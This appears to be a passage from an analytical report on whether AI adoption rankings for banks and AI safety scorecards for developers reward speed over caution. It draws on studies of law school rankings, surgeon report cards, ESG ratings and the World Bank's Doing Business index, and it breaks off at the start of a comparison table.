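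Disclosure probably encourages caution most when a developer commits itself in advance. Seven of the 13 developers in the 2025 index had published the levels of risk at which they would add safeguards or withhold a model. Publishing these rules lets outsiders see when a company changes them. Critics could object when Anthropic and Meta weakened their promises to pause, because both companies had published the old and new versions.

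## Do banks chase their AI ranking?

Evident scores banks repeatedly, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does with AI developers. A bank chases its ranking if it acts differently in order to rank higher, for example by publishing more about its AI, hiring more engineers or deploying a system sooner. There is good evidence that some banks value their rank, and some evidence that Evident has encouraged them to disclose more. But there is almost no evidence that any bank has deployed AI sooner to move up.

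### Publicity

Banks advertise high rankings. JPMorganChase (2025) announced its first place within a week of the results, along with its third place on Fortune's list. CommBank (2025) announced its fourth place on the day of publication and added that it had tied for first on talent development and responsible AI leadership. Dave McKay, the chief executive of RBC, called the bank's 2026 result "proof" that its investment in AI creates a competitive advantage. When Emirates NBD came first in the Middle East and Africa edition, the Dubai Media Office, the city government's publicity office, spread the news in *Emirates NBD ranked first in the inaugural Evident AI Index for Banks*.

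Evident's co-founder, Mousavizadeh, contributed to this publicity by supplying friendly quotations for both CommBank's and RBC's announcements. Bankers also add to the index's credibility. Mark Nasila, a senior data executive at the South African bank FNB, saw its regional edition as a sign that AI in banking can now be usefully compared (Nasila (2026), in *This is the year of enterprise AI*).

These announcements are weak evidence that banks chase their ranking, because a company will announce an award even if it never tried to win it. They also come mainly from banks near the top, since a bank in 45th place has no reason to announce its rank.

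CommBank's use of the ranking is more troubling. *CBA 2024 Sustainability Reporting* (2024), part of its annual report, lists the bank's joint first place for responsible AI leadership as a governance achievement. Evident awards that place to the banks that share the most about their guardrails, but a shareholder could easily read it as an outside judgment of how well the guardrails work.

### What Evident sells to the banks it ranks

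Evident believes that "rankings ultimately drive behavioural change", and it sells services to the people in a bank who could make that change. It invites AI strategy teams to use the index's metrics to shape their company's strategy, and offers to help communications leaders make their company's AI work more visible. Much of the Leadership pillar measures visibility, so a communications team that accepts this help could raise the bank's score without changing any of its systems.

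A bank can also pay Evident to "unpack" its standing in the index, or to compare its use cases, spending and returns privately with those of other institutions. Evident advertises a dashboard with the index's methodology and raw data on its members' website. Its *Membership Agreement* bars members from giving outside consultants access to the dashboard.

The dashboard probably gives paying banks an advantage even if Evident scores everyone fairly, because they can use the raw data to find out where they are losing points. The public methodology lists only groups of indicators, such as "Hiring Initiatives" or "CEO", so other banks have to guess.

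Evident's *Principles of Independence* sets out safeguards against favouritism. Evident uses only public data and chooses which banks to rank without regard to whether they are clients. Its employees may not own shares in the ranked companies or exchange gifts with them. Its research department is separate from sales, although researchers may explain technical details of the index to clients. Evident also says it earns nothing from AI vendors that sell to banks, which sets it apart from ServiceNow and Cisco.

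These are sensible rules, and the reliance on public data is the most useful because it lets outsiders check at least some of the scores. But the rules leave two gaps. First, Evident's founders make all decisions about the index and own most of the company, so the people who control the research also benefit from sales. Second, the principles don't require Evident to name its clients. Without a client list, outsiders can't check whether clients rank higher or rise faster than other banks.

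Even if clients rose faster, it would be hard to know why. A bank that has decided to spend heavily on AI is more likely to buy Evident's services and to hire the staff that raise its score. Banks may also subscribe for research and conferences without caring much about their rank.

### More disclosure

Banks have been publishing more of what the index counts. The figures in the table come from Jones (2025), *JPMorgan Chase out in front*; Mousavizadeh and Ayles; and Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), *Bank Full Monty*.

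| What the bank made public | Banks (of 50) | A year or less later |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of AI use cases | 12 (2024) | 25 (2025) |
| At least one use case with a stated result | 26 (2024) | 32 (2025) |
| A press release about AI | 43 (2024) | 48 (2025) |
| A chief executive's interview focused on AI | 31 (2024) | 36 (2025) |
| Projected or actual return on all its AI | 8 (October 2025) | 17 (August 2026) |

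In a report on how banks communicate, Evident (2024) warned that chief executives stay silent on AI "at their own risk", and named five who "get it". It counted more than 1,250 references to AI in the banks' annual reports, press releases and LinkedIn posts, up 59% in a year. But it also called a growing volume of such references "empty calories" unless banks gave details. By its count, 15 banks made substantive disclosures in 2024, up from six a year earlier.

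In August 2026, Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote that banks were finally reporting their returns after years of requests from "the market – and yes, us". They have an interest in claiming some of the credit, but they mention the market first. Still, a bank's communications team would plausibly respond to a well-known publisher that asks for a particular number every year and ranks the bank partly on the answer.

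A bank can disclose more AI use without using more AI, for example by first reporting in 2025 the 60 systems it already had in 2024. Published totals may also include systems that don't work yet. Charles Schwab, which climbed 14 places in 2025, reported more than 90 use cases "in development".

#### How Lloyds rose 12 places

Lloyds Banking Group is the best-known case of a bank that disclosed more about its AI work and rose in the ranking, moving from 27th to 15th in 2025. Mousavizadeh told reporters that its ranking had improved because it was sharing more details of its use cases and plans. But she attributed this openness to a "mindset shift" at the bank, which had set up a central AI team and hired more AI staff. Lloyds also filed a patent that year for a system that produces 92% fewer false alarms about cyberattacks, and it launched Athena, its first large generative AI product.

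The 2025 results from Evident allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of change contributed. Lloyds gained 12 places on Talent, 2 on Innovation, 20 on Leadership and 14 on Transparency. Multiplying each gain by the weight of the pillar gives

0.45 × 12 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.10 × 14 = 5.4 + 0.6 + 3.0 + 1.4 = 10.4

Talent accounts for just over half of the total. Leadership and Transparency, which depend heavily on what a bank chooses to publish, account for about 42%. The split is approximate because it relies on ranks, but hiring probably mattered at least as much as openness.

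CaixaBank, by contrast, climbed 28 places on Leadership in 2025 but stayed 41st overall. By the same calculation, it gained 4.2 points on Leadership but lost 4.1 on the other pillars.

The three banks that climbed furthest that year (Groupe BPCE, Charles Schwab and Lloyds) each improved on all four pillars. If they were trying to please Evident, they did so partly through hiring and research, which cost far more than a press release. It seems more likely that they were investing in AI for business reasons and talked about it more as they had more to report. They may also have polished their disclosures with Evident in mind, but we can't separate the two explanations using the rankings alone.

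### RBC's bonus scorecard

The strongest evidence, though not proof, that a bank deliberately pursues a higher AI ranking comes from RBC. Its *Management Proxy Circular* (2026), which explains executive pay to shareholders, lists the bank's Evident rank among the results the board considered when it set annual bonuses.

Financial results determine 60% of the target bonus, client satisfaction 10%, and risk and strategy 30%. RBC cites its third-place global rank in the risk and strategy part as an example of creating value for clients. McKay's target for that part was C$1.2 million, and he received C$2.16 million.

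The Evident rank is unlikely to have added much to McKay's pay. RBC lists 49 results under risk and strategy, including its credit ratings and a charity race. If the board had weighted them equally, the rank would have been worth about C$44,000 of the C$22.09 million McKay was awarded for the year. RBC describes no formula for combining the results, so this figure is only an illustration.

RBC reports its third place in the Evident ranking as an achievement, along with many other prizes and rankings, including awards for its cash machines and its loyalty programme. It does not say that it aimed for that rank. Its stated AI goal is to generate up to C$1 billion in value from AI by 2027. The chair and McKay cite that goal and the Evident rank side by side in their letter to shareholders.

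The scorecard also gives executives a much stronger incentive for caution than anything in Evident's index. The board can adjust a bonus for risk, including misconduct, by −100% to +25%. An executive who rushed out a lending system that went badly wrong could lose the whole bonus, whereas rising a few places in the ranking would at most slightly increase one part of it. The board made no risk adjustment for 2025.

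An executive who knows that the board sees the rank has some reason to protect it. Evidence that the board sees the rank is better than a press release because it connects the rank to decisions inside the bank. But no bank seems to have published a target rank, and no executive appears to have said publicly that a bank launched a system to improve its position. Banks would have little reason to disclose either, so the lack of public evidence doesn't rule out internal targets.

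### Other reasons to deploy and announce

Investors give banks a more obvious reason to deploy AI and talk about it. Santander told them in March 2026 that it aimed to add at least €1 billion of value from AI by 2028, about 70% of it from lower costs, and it now reports its progress every quarter. Marta Garcia de Oteyza, who leads its data and AI strategy, told Evident that this aligns the organisation around a clear goal. A bank that has to satisfy analysts every quarter probably feels more pressure from them than from an annual ranking. The Logic reported that shareholders were concerned about how open Canada's six biggest banks were about AI. RBC is one of the six, so its disclosures may be meant to reassure shareholders as much as to improve its rank.

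Banks also copy one another and buy from the same suppliers. Of the 50 banks Evident tracks, 40 have at least one use case that runs on OpenAI's technology. When OpenAI releases a better model, most of them can build on it at about the same time, which would produce a wave of announcements even without Evident's ranking.

Some regulators also want banks to adopt AI faster. In August 2026 the governor of the Reserve Bank of India told the country's lenders to accelerate their use of AI. Evident's 2025 ranking included no Indian banks, so they face this pressure without being ranked.

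Cost can also decide when a bank expands a system. *Agentic slowdown* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports that the Canadian bank CIBC was testing a new version of its internal AI platform with 300 employees in the summer of 2026. An executive said the bank hoped to cut the cost to about $25 per user a month, which would let it afford the platform for 20,000 employees. If CIBC reaches that figure and rolls the platform out, its deployment will jump for a reason unrelated to its rank.

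All of these pressures have grown during the years the index has existed, so one would expect disclosure or deployment to rise whether banks were chasing their ranking or ignoring it.

### Evidence against chasing

Banks announced a record 93 AI use cases in the second quarter of 2026. Evident found that the share of new use cases with a disclosed result fell that quarter from 41% to 27%, or about 25 of the 93, and the share that were agents fell from 30% to 17%, or about 16. These declines suggest that the record may not reflect a race to impress.

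| New use cases | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 93 |
| With a disclosed result | 26 | 25 |
| Agents | 19 | 16 |

The whole increase came from ordinary tools and from announcements without results. Evident rewards reported outcomes, so banks that were tailoring their announcements to the index should have attached more results to them. But Evident also gives credit for disclosed use cases, and announcing one without a result takes little effort, so a bank that wanted to look busy might behave this way.

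The fall in agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mousavizadeh and Ayles attribute it largely to banks giving agents bigger jobs, which means the agents take longer to build. At Wells Fargo, for example, the mortgage process has about 1,100 steps, and the bank may not learn for five years whether a decision to lend was right. Six banks still launched their first agent that quarter. None of the indicator groups in Evident's public methodology mentions agents, so a bank would gain little in the ranking by rushing them. The slowdown shows that banks will take their time when the work is difficult, but it doesn't test whether they would do so even if it lowered their rank.

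Lloyds is a better test. Its chief executive, Charlie Nunn, declined to give investors a figure for the value of AI in 2030, although publishing one might have earned the bank credit under Leadership. He said the bank could not control how customers would take up the technology. He also worried that any figure might "look unambitious by 2030", so he was thinking about appearances as well as accuracy. Lloyds had already published a nearer-term figure, £100 million from its generative AI. Nunn's refusal shows that a bank that had recently gained from disclosure would not disclose everything, but Lloyds probably lost very little by it.

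The growth in responsible AI staff is also hard to explain simply as banks chasing their ranking. A bank responding to Evident's shift of weight from Transparency to Talent would have spent its extra money on engineers. Yet responsible AI staff at the 50 banks more than doubled in the year to October 2025, while AI staff overall grew by a little over 25%. Responsible AI teams started small, which makes doubling easier, and new laws gave banks other reasons to expand them. Still, the comparison suggests that something besides Evident's weights drove the hiring.

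### How a study could separate the explanations

Researchers could compare banks before and after Evident began to rank them. Candidates include the banks that joined when the index expanded in November 2023, a change that JPMorganChase (2023) noted, and those in the two regional editions of 2026. Similar banks that remained unranked would show what would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of being ranked is

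(ranked banks after − ranked banks before) − (unranked banks after − unranked banks before)

Suppose newly ranked banks go from 4 AI press releases a year to 10, while comparable unranked banks go from 4 to 8. The ranking would then account for 2 of the 6 additional releases, and other influences, such as investors and suppliers, would account for the other 4.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ranking, and Evident's way of choosing banks makes that doubtful. Evident says it adds banks based on their importance to global debates about AI, so a bank that is about to expand its AI work may be more likely to enter the ranking. Researchers could partly address this by matching banks on size and country, and by checking that both groups had followed similar trends for several years beforehand. The original 23 banks help little here because Evident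 first ranked them in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a widespread rush into AI.

Another test is whether banks respond when an index changes its weights, which alters how much each activity counts towards their rank but not which banks are ranked. After Evident gave more weight to Talent, banks that chase the ranking should have hired more AI staff than their earlier growth would predict, and published less about responsible AI. But the change was small and coincided with Evident's wider redesign of the index. A larger change on a known date would be easier to study.

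It would also help to compare what Evident counts with similar material that it doesn't. If a bank began mentioning AI much more often in its annual report, press releases and LinkedIn posts, but hardly more often in its staff magazine or submissions to regulators, it was probably writing for an audience that included Evident. Investors also read annual reports and press releases, so LinkedIn might be the most revealing of the three.

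None of these tests alone would show whether the ranking makes banks less careful. For that, researchers would need the dates when a bank finished testing each system, approved it and launched it. Banks rarely publish these dates, but their supervisors could ask for them. Shorter testing periods after a bank entered the ranking, with no change at comparable unranked banks, would be good evidence that the ranking had led banks to trade caution for speed.

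## What rankings did to law schools, heart surgeons and polluting firms

Nobody appears to have run such a study on banks, but researchers have compared hospitals and polluting companies before and after they were publicly rated. Others have closely studied rankings of American law schools and of countries' business rules. All four are cases of reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them.

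### Law schools

The magazine US News & World Report ranks American law schools every year. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on 136 long interviews, mainly with law school administrators and teachers. Many of them disliked the ranking and thought its methods poor, but reacted to it anyway. The pair's *Rating the Rankings* (2009) describes champagne at schools that rise and emergency meetings at schools that fall. A change in rank affects how many people apply and what alumni think of the school, so even a dean who thinks the ranking is nonsense has to care about it.

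The 2007 article describes two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a judgement comes true because people act on it. If two equally good schools land seven places apart by chance, strong applicants choose the higher one, its average test scores rise, and the next year its lead reflects a real difference. Opinion surveys can have the same effect. They made up 40% of the US News score at the time, and the academics, lawyers and judges who answered them knew little about most of the schools, so they may well have relied on the previous year's ranking. Fortune's peer votes on corporate AI could reinforce earlier rankings in the same way.

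The other mechanism is commensuration, which means reducing unlike things to one scale. A school that trains working parents to practise in their home town and a school that supplies Wall Street firms do different jobs, but once both have a number, one looks better than the other. It also becomes harder to justify spending on anything the formula omits. Tiny differences start to look meaningful, because schools with nearly equal scores can still be ranked 19th and 20th.

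Both mechanisms changed how law schools used their money. Schools shifted scholarships from students who needed them to applicants with high admissions test scores, because the typical score counted towards the rank. They also spent more on brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent hours tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs, which left less time for helping current students find work.

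Some schools improved their figures without improving anything else. They put applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, whose students US News did not count at the time, or gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. Others asked professors to take leave in the spring, since US News counted teachers in the autumn.

Interviews are good evidence of how administrators reasoned, because the people who made the decisions explained them. They can't show how common each trick was, or how much scholarship money would have moved anyway as schools competed for students. People who resent a ranking may also blame it for too much. The rankings did help applicants compare schools on figures that had been hard to find in one place.

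### Heart surgery

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates in November of that year.

A raw death rate would punish surgeons who accept the most difficult cases, so both states used risk adjustment. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from facts in the medical record, such as age and diabetes. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect from an average surgeon with the same patients. A common form of the calculation is

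adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × average death rate in the state

If a state's average death rate is 3%, a surgeon who loses five of 100 very ill patients, when six were expected to die, has an adjusted rate of 5/6 × 3% = 2.5%. A colleague who operates on 100 healthier patients and loses three, when two deaths were expected, has an adjusted rate of 3/2 × 3% = 4.5%. The first surgeon rightly gets the better rate, even though more of her patients died.

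The model can only adjust for what is in the record. If two patients are both listed as diabetic but the surgeon can see that one is far frailer, turning that patient away improves the surgeon's adjusted death rate. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two more reasons to avoid the sick. Skill probably matters less on easy cases, so a poor surgeon who sticks to them is hard to tell from a good one. And because each surgeon has relatively few patients, a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a public list, which hurts more than equally good luck helps.

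In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Dranove and colleagues measured the effect using the 1987 to 1994 records of older patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Their data covered about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.8 million heart attack patients. The heart attack patients make the study convincing because they show what happened to people who might have needed surgery, including those who never got it. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a surgeon can decline it, but a hospital generally has to take whoever arrives with a heart attack.

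Relative to other states, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill, judging by their hospital bills and days in hospital the year before. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. The table shows what happened to heart attack patients within a year. "Sicker" patients are those who had also been in hospital during the previous year.

| Outcome | Usual rate | Estimated effect of the report cards, in percentage points |
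|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery, all patients | 13.1% | +0.6 to +0.9 |
| Artery-opening by balloon (angioplasty), sicker patients | 8.8% | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, sicker patients | 9.4% | +2.1 to +2.3 |
| Another heart attack, sicker patients | 5.5% | +0.4 to +0.5 |

All of the additional bypass operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. The sicker patients did worse.

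Yet the death rate among people who had bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, so readers of the report cards would have thought care was improving. An invented example shows how both can happen. Fifty frail patients each have a 10% chance of dying with surgery and a 20% chance without it. Fifty sturdy patients each have a 2% chance of dying with surgery. If surgeons operate on everyone, six of the 100 patients die. If they turn away the frail, the death rate among those who have surgery drops from 6% to 2%, but 11 of the 100 patients die. Risk adjustment corrects for this only if the records include the patients' frailty.

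#### The case for the report cards

Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in care. Poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated ones gained market share. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at surgery patients, but attributed it to surgeons choosing healthier patients. They did find one real benefit in that teaching hospitals, which were probably the better hospitals, took on more of the severe cases.

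Some of Dranove and colleagues' results are shaky. The rise in deaths among sicker patients was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the rise in costs was not significant when they compared the two states only with their neighbours. The evidence for an increase in heart failure is stronger, but the increase is larger than the fall in angioplasty, and sicker patients had about as many bypasses as before. Patients in the two states also waited longer for treatment. Dranove and colleagues suggest these delays, together with other changes in practice they could not observe, explain the rest of the increase. They may be right, but they are guessing about the unobserved changes.

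The study also covers at most the first four years. In the long run, bad surgeons might give up bypass surgery and others might invest in getting better. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this and a later study that report cards improve quality only when they are public, but that publishing them also leads surgeons to select patients. If so, it's hard to get the improvement in quality without some patient selection.

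### Environmental and charity ratings

KLD, an American rating firm, scored companies on social and environmental conduct for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected the worst-rated firms to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to benefit them. They used a large expansion in KLD's coverage to track the environmental performance of several hundred firms. Firms with poor first ratings did improve more than others. Most of the difference came from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that had cheap ways to improve.

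A heavy polluter may clean up without any rating, since it has the most room to improve and a bad year often precedes a better one. But that doesn't easily explain why the effect was concentrated in regulated industries, where a bad reputation can attract inspectors as well as drive away investors. The finding supports the fairly modest claim that embarrassment works when the fix is cheap and someone with power is paying attention.

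Praise had the opposite effect in another KLD rating. In the early 1990s, KLD labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of pre-tax profits to charity, and hoped the rest would catch up. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report that the rest did not respond, while the generous companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. They suspect that managers feared looking wasteful to shareholders, and found that analysts and institutional investors eventually penalised well-rated firms. The new average was also close to KLD's threshold, so some managers may have learned from the rating how much they needed to give to be labelled generous.

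KLD's bad marks were more informative than its good ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's environmental "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well, and that firms with more of them went on to pollute slightly more. Its "strengths" did not accurately predict either pollution or violations of the rules. The difference matters for an index such as Evident's, which has no published group of indicators for harm.

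Ratings may also affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied KLD's environmental ratings, accounting for both a firm's own rating and the share of its peers that KLD rated. If unrated firms also respond to the ratings, comparing them with rated firms understates the ratings' effect. A study of banks would face the same problem, because an unranked bank can read Evident's list and copy the leaders.

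### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The Doing Business index ranked about 190 countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized domestic company. Its publisher, the World Bank, lent money and sold advice to the governments it ranked, and answered to them as shareholders.

Governments cared a great deal about their rank. *Doing Business*, a review by outside economists (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), reports that the Bank tied 681 projects worth $15.5 billion in lending to the index in some way. Some countries made useful reforms, while others adjusted minor technical rules that were easy to change and might raise their rank.

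Such adjustments could work because the index mostly measured rules on paper. Experts estimated what a hypothetical company would face if it obeyed every regulation, including those that real companies ignored. Making it quicker to register a company directly improved a country's score. But a 2014 review cited by Alfaro and colleagues found that most reforms that made registration easier for very small businesses produced only a modest increase in registered firms, or none.

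#### Changing the data

World Bank staff also changed figures. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

In October 2017 a finished draft of the report placed China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but countries close to it had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about their rank for months, and the Bank needed China's support for a capital increase it was negotiating. Staff considered adding Hong Kong's data, which would have put China 70th, and using only the higher-scoring of the two Chinese cities in the survey. They dropped both ideas and then changed three data points, one of which concerned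 a law on secured loans. China's score rose by less than one point, and the published report ranked it 78th.

Machen and colleagues attributed the changes to pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, but found no proof that Kim directly ordered illegitimate changes. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva rejected the findings about her role.

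For the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time, partly on matters the index covered. Machen and colleagues think a senior official probably wanted to reward the country for its importance to the Bank, including those contracts. They warn that such services can give "the impression of a pay-to-play scheme", which is a weaker claim than that Saudi Arabia bought its place.

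Managers had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data, according to an internal audit cited in the Financial Express' *External review unearths deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings*. Many employees told Machen and colleagues that they feared retaliation if they objected.

The World Bank (2021) ended its *Doing Business* report on 16 September 2021. Alfaro and colleagues had just advised it to keep collecting the data but drop the total score and country ranks, which they thought invited interference. In 2013, an earlier panel had also recommended dropping the ranks. The Bank soon planned a replacement, according to *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the Bank.

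Evident also sells advice to those it ranks, but there is no evidence that it has altered a bank's score, and no bank has the kind of power over it that China had over the World Bank. It does share a less obvious risk with the World Bank, because a publisher that sells help with a ranking benefits when its clients rise and would find it awkward to tell them that their new rank means little.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

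#### Who uses the ranking

Law school applicants use the ranking to make a major life decision, but hardly anyone opens a bank account because of Evident's list, so banks lack the strongest part of the law schools' feedback loop. Recruitment could create a weaker loop. If AI engineers prefer highly ranked banks, a good rank helps a bank hire them, which could raise its score because staff account for much of the 45% weight on Talent. This is plausible, but there seems to be no evidence on whether engineers look at the ranking when they choose an employer.

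Safety scorecards have a better chance of reaching people who can act on them, because businesses choose which developer to buy from and regulators are writing rules for developers. Chatterji and Toffel's results suggest that a bad grade would matter most where regulators are already watching. But customers who want the most capable model may buy it even if its developer got a D for safety.

#### What a lost place costs

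A surgeon at the bottom of a public list could lose patients and a reputation, whereas Goldman Sachs lost only some prestige when it dropped out of Evident's top ten in 2026. With so little at stake, banks would probably start with the easy responses, such as publishing more about their AI, and be much less willing to rush a risky system into use. The evidence on banks so far fits that pattern.

Companies gave less to charity once a rating drew attention to giving that their investors considered a waste. An AI developer known for caution might worry that its investors would react the same way, particularly if it needs to raise a lot of money. A few months after coming first in the Future of Life Institute's winter grades, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Nothing suggests that the grade played a part, but the case shows that a company may not keep up the conduct it was praised for.

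#### How easily the number moves

Adoption indices are at least as easy to game as the law school ranking was. The first edition of Evident's index counted people by their job titles on LinkedIn, so a bank could have raised its score by renaming its analysts "data scientists". Press releases and published principles also cost little, though patents and experienced engineers are expensive.

Test results and incident records are closer to what people care about, as death rates were in heart surgery, but companies can improve both through selection. A developer can publish only the tests its model passed. A bank that would lose points for every incident could keep AI away from complicated cases, such as customers in debt, where mistakes are most likely.

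The comparison with surgery only partly fits corporate AI, because avoiding hard cases may not harm the customer. In New York and Pennsylvania it did harm because the patients needed the operation, and those whom every good surgeon avoided might go without the best treatment. If a bank doesn't use AI to advise a customer in debt, that customer may get a human adviser instead and could be better off. Avoiding such cases may be what a careful company ought to do, at least until it has tested the system on people like that customer.

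## Adoption indices and safety scorecards compared on a delayed launch

Testing an AI system on the kinds of customers who will use it takes a bank time and may lower its place in the rankings. An invented example gives an idea of how far. A bank is preparing an AI agent that answers customers' questions and moves money between their accounts. It postpones the launch from 1 June to 1 December 2026 for more testing. In July it also withdraws another tool, which summarises complaints, because staff have found errors in its summaries.

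Both decisions would probably lower the bank's scores in the adoption indices slightly, and neither would earn credit in itself. In that sense the indices reward speed over caution, but so weakly that the bank could offset the loss by hiring a few people. A developer that delays a model does better on the safety scorecards, provided it uses the time for testing and publishes the results.

### The bank in Evident's index

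Neither decision changes the bank's staff, research, patents or investments. Under Evident's stated method, the bank's Talent and Innovation scores, which make up 75% of the total, therefore stay the same.

The effect on Leadership is an inference. Evident counts disclosed use cases and reported returns under Leadership. The bank can't report a return on an agent that isn't running, but if it announced the agent in May, it might keep the credit for that disclosure throughout the delay.

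The same may be true of the withdrawn tool. Evident also tracks every AI use case that the 50 banks publicly announce, and the tracker's description doesn't mention removing tools that a bank later drops. If the index works the same way, a bank that quietly withdraws a tool keeps its credit for it, while one that announces the withdrawal risks losing that credit.

A rough calculation suggests how small the loss is. Suppose Evident splits Leadership evenly among its four groups of indicators, so that the group called "Content" is worth 3.75 points out of 100. Suppose also that this group depends only on the number of disclosed use cases, with full marks for 50. Each missing use case then costs

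3.75 / 50 = 0.075 points

and the two decisions together cost 0.15, or somewhat more if the bank would also have reported returns. In Evident's first edition, 2.4 points separated second place from third.

The bank could recover this loss by hiring model-risk staff to do the testing. If Evident also splits Talent evenly, the measure of model-risk staff makes up 7.5% of the total score, so hiring enough of them to gain two points on that measure would add 0.15 to the total. But the bank would gain the same 0.15 if it hired them, ignored their advice and launched on 1 June.

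Launching a customer-facing agent early doesn't guarantee a high ranking either. Mousavizadeh and Ayles described Capital One's car-buying tool, Chat Concierge, as one of the first and only customer-facing agents in banking, but Capital One ranked only 20th on Leadership that year.

The effect of a delay also depends on when it falls. Evident publishes its bank ranking in October, so a delay from June to December probably misses one edition, while a delay from January to July might miss none. Rivals also keep deploying AI during the delay, and a bank in the crowded middle of the table could lose a place or two even if its own score barely changed. In October 2026 Evident reported that banks' AI deployment had moved nearly three times faster than in previous years.

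### The bank in Fortune's list and Cisco's survey

The delay is a bigger problem for the bank in Fortune's list. ETR polled technology leaders from 10 July to 11 August 2026, when the invented agent was still in testing. If this was the bank's only agent, its respondent would have skipped the detailed questions about agents, which Fortune says were only for companies with agents in production. If the bank had other agents in production, the respondent would have described a smaller operation without this one, presumably lowering the bank's score.

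The rest is also inference. Fortune's self-report questions cover return on investment and spending. Six months of testing costs money and brings in no revenue, so it could raise the reported spending and lower the reported return. Fortune doesn't publish its weights, so outsiders can't tell which would matter more. Competitors also rate the bank's governance and future prospects. They might admire the extra testing, if they hear about it, or take the delay as a sign of technical trouble. Withdrawing the complaints tool would probably change few answers, unless the errors had become public.

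A delay could lower the bank's score even after the launch, because the ranking includes a score carried over from the previous year. Suppose the old score again has an invented weight of 20%, and the delay takes five points off the bank's survey result in 2026. Its total that year falls by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. If Fortune carries scores over again in 2027, the bank's total is still 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points lower that year, even if its survey result recovers fully.

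The delay may or may not lower the bank's score in Cisco's survey, because Cisco doesn't list its 49 indicators. Cisco gives partial deployment only 25% to 50% of an indicator's marks. If one indicator concerns AI agents, and the delay moves the bank from full to partial deployment, the bank would lose 50 to 75 points on that indicator. With equal weights, its total would fall by 1.0 to 1.5 points, enough to move a bank with a score of 86 out of the top class.

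But the indicators may also include safeguards. If the bank uses the six months to finish installing a partly installed monitoring system, it could gain as much as it lost. Withdrawing the tool probably makes no difference, because Cisco scores an organisation's overall level of deployment and one complaints tool is a small part of that.

Cisco's commentary is less neutral than its scoring. It presents Pacesetters' being four times more likely than others to move AI pilots into production as a strength, and the bank's agent would remain a pilot for six more months. But Cisco (2025) also credits Pacesetters' foresight and governance with helping them stop security problems from compounding, and a bank that delays an agent to fix its security is following that advice.

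### A developer that waits

Suppose a developer postpones the release of a new model from 1 May to 1 November 2026. It uses the time to give outside experts access to the model and to run a human uplift trial.

The Future of Life Institute's Risk Assessment domain covers both activities, and the Future of Life Institute says that the focus there is on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". The developer's grade should therefore rise, although that is an inference, since reviewers use their own judgement. If they raised it from a C+ to a B, the overall score would increase by

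(3.0 − 2.3) / 6 ≈ 0.12

For Google DeepMind, a gain of that size would mean moving from 2.01 to 2.13, which is still a C.

The credit would also come late. The institute says the domain covers a company's current flagship model, and it stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June. Reviewers would presumably have graded the older model, and the new tests would have counted only in a later edition.

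When a developer delays a public launch, its own staff may already rely on the model. The institute's company survey includes three questions about internal use, and it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks before broad internal use "rather than after". A developer that tested for six months while thousands of employees used the model might get less credit than it expected.

Suppose the developer also withdraws an older model that gave some users dangerous medical advice. Under the institute's stated method, a publicly reported incident would count against the developer, and a prompt withdrawal should reduce the penalty. If the developer found the fault itself and removed the model before anyone else noticed, reviewers might never hear of it.

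The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives no points for the delay itself. Under its stated rules, the developer would earn a point for publishing the results of its risk tests, and perhaps a few more for describing its safeguards. The rules suggest that waiting would not lower its score as long as it still released a model that year.

Publishers have a sensible reason not to give points for a delay alone. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A publisher that counted only weeks off the market would have credited Anthropic with restraint for a suspension it did not choose. Companies also postpone models because they are short of chips or the model isn't good enough to sell.

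### The five rankings side by side

The table compares the published methods and marks whether the answers about delays and incidents are stated in them or inferred.

| | Evident | Fortune AIQ | Cisco | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
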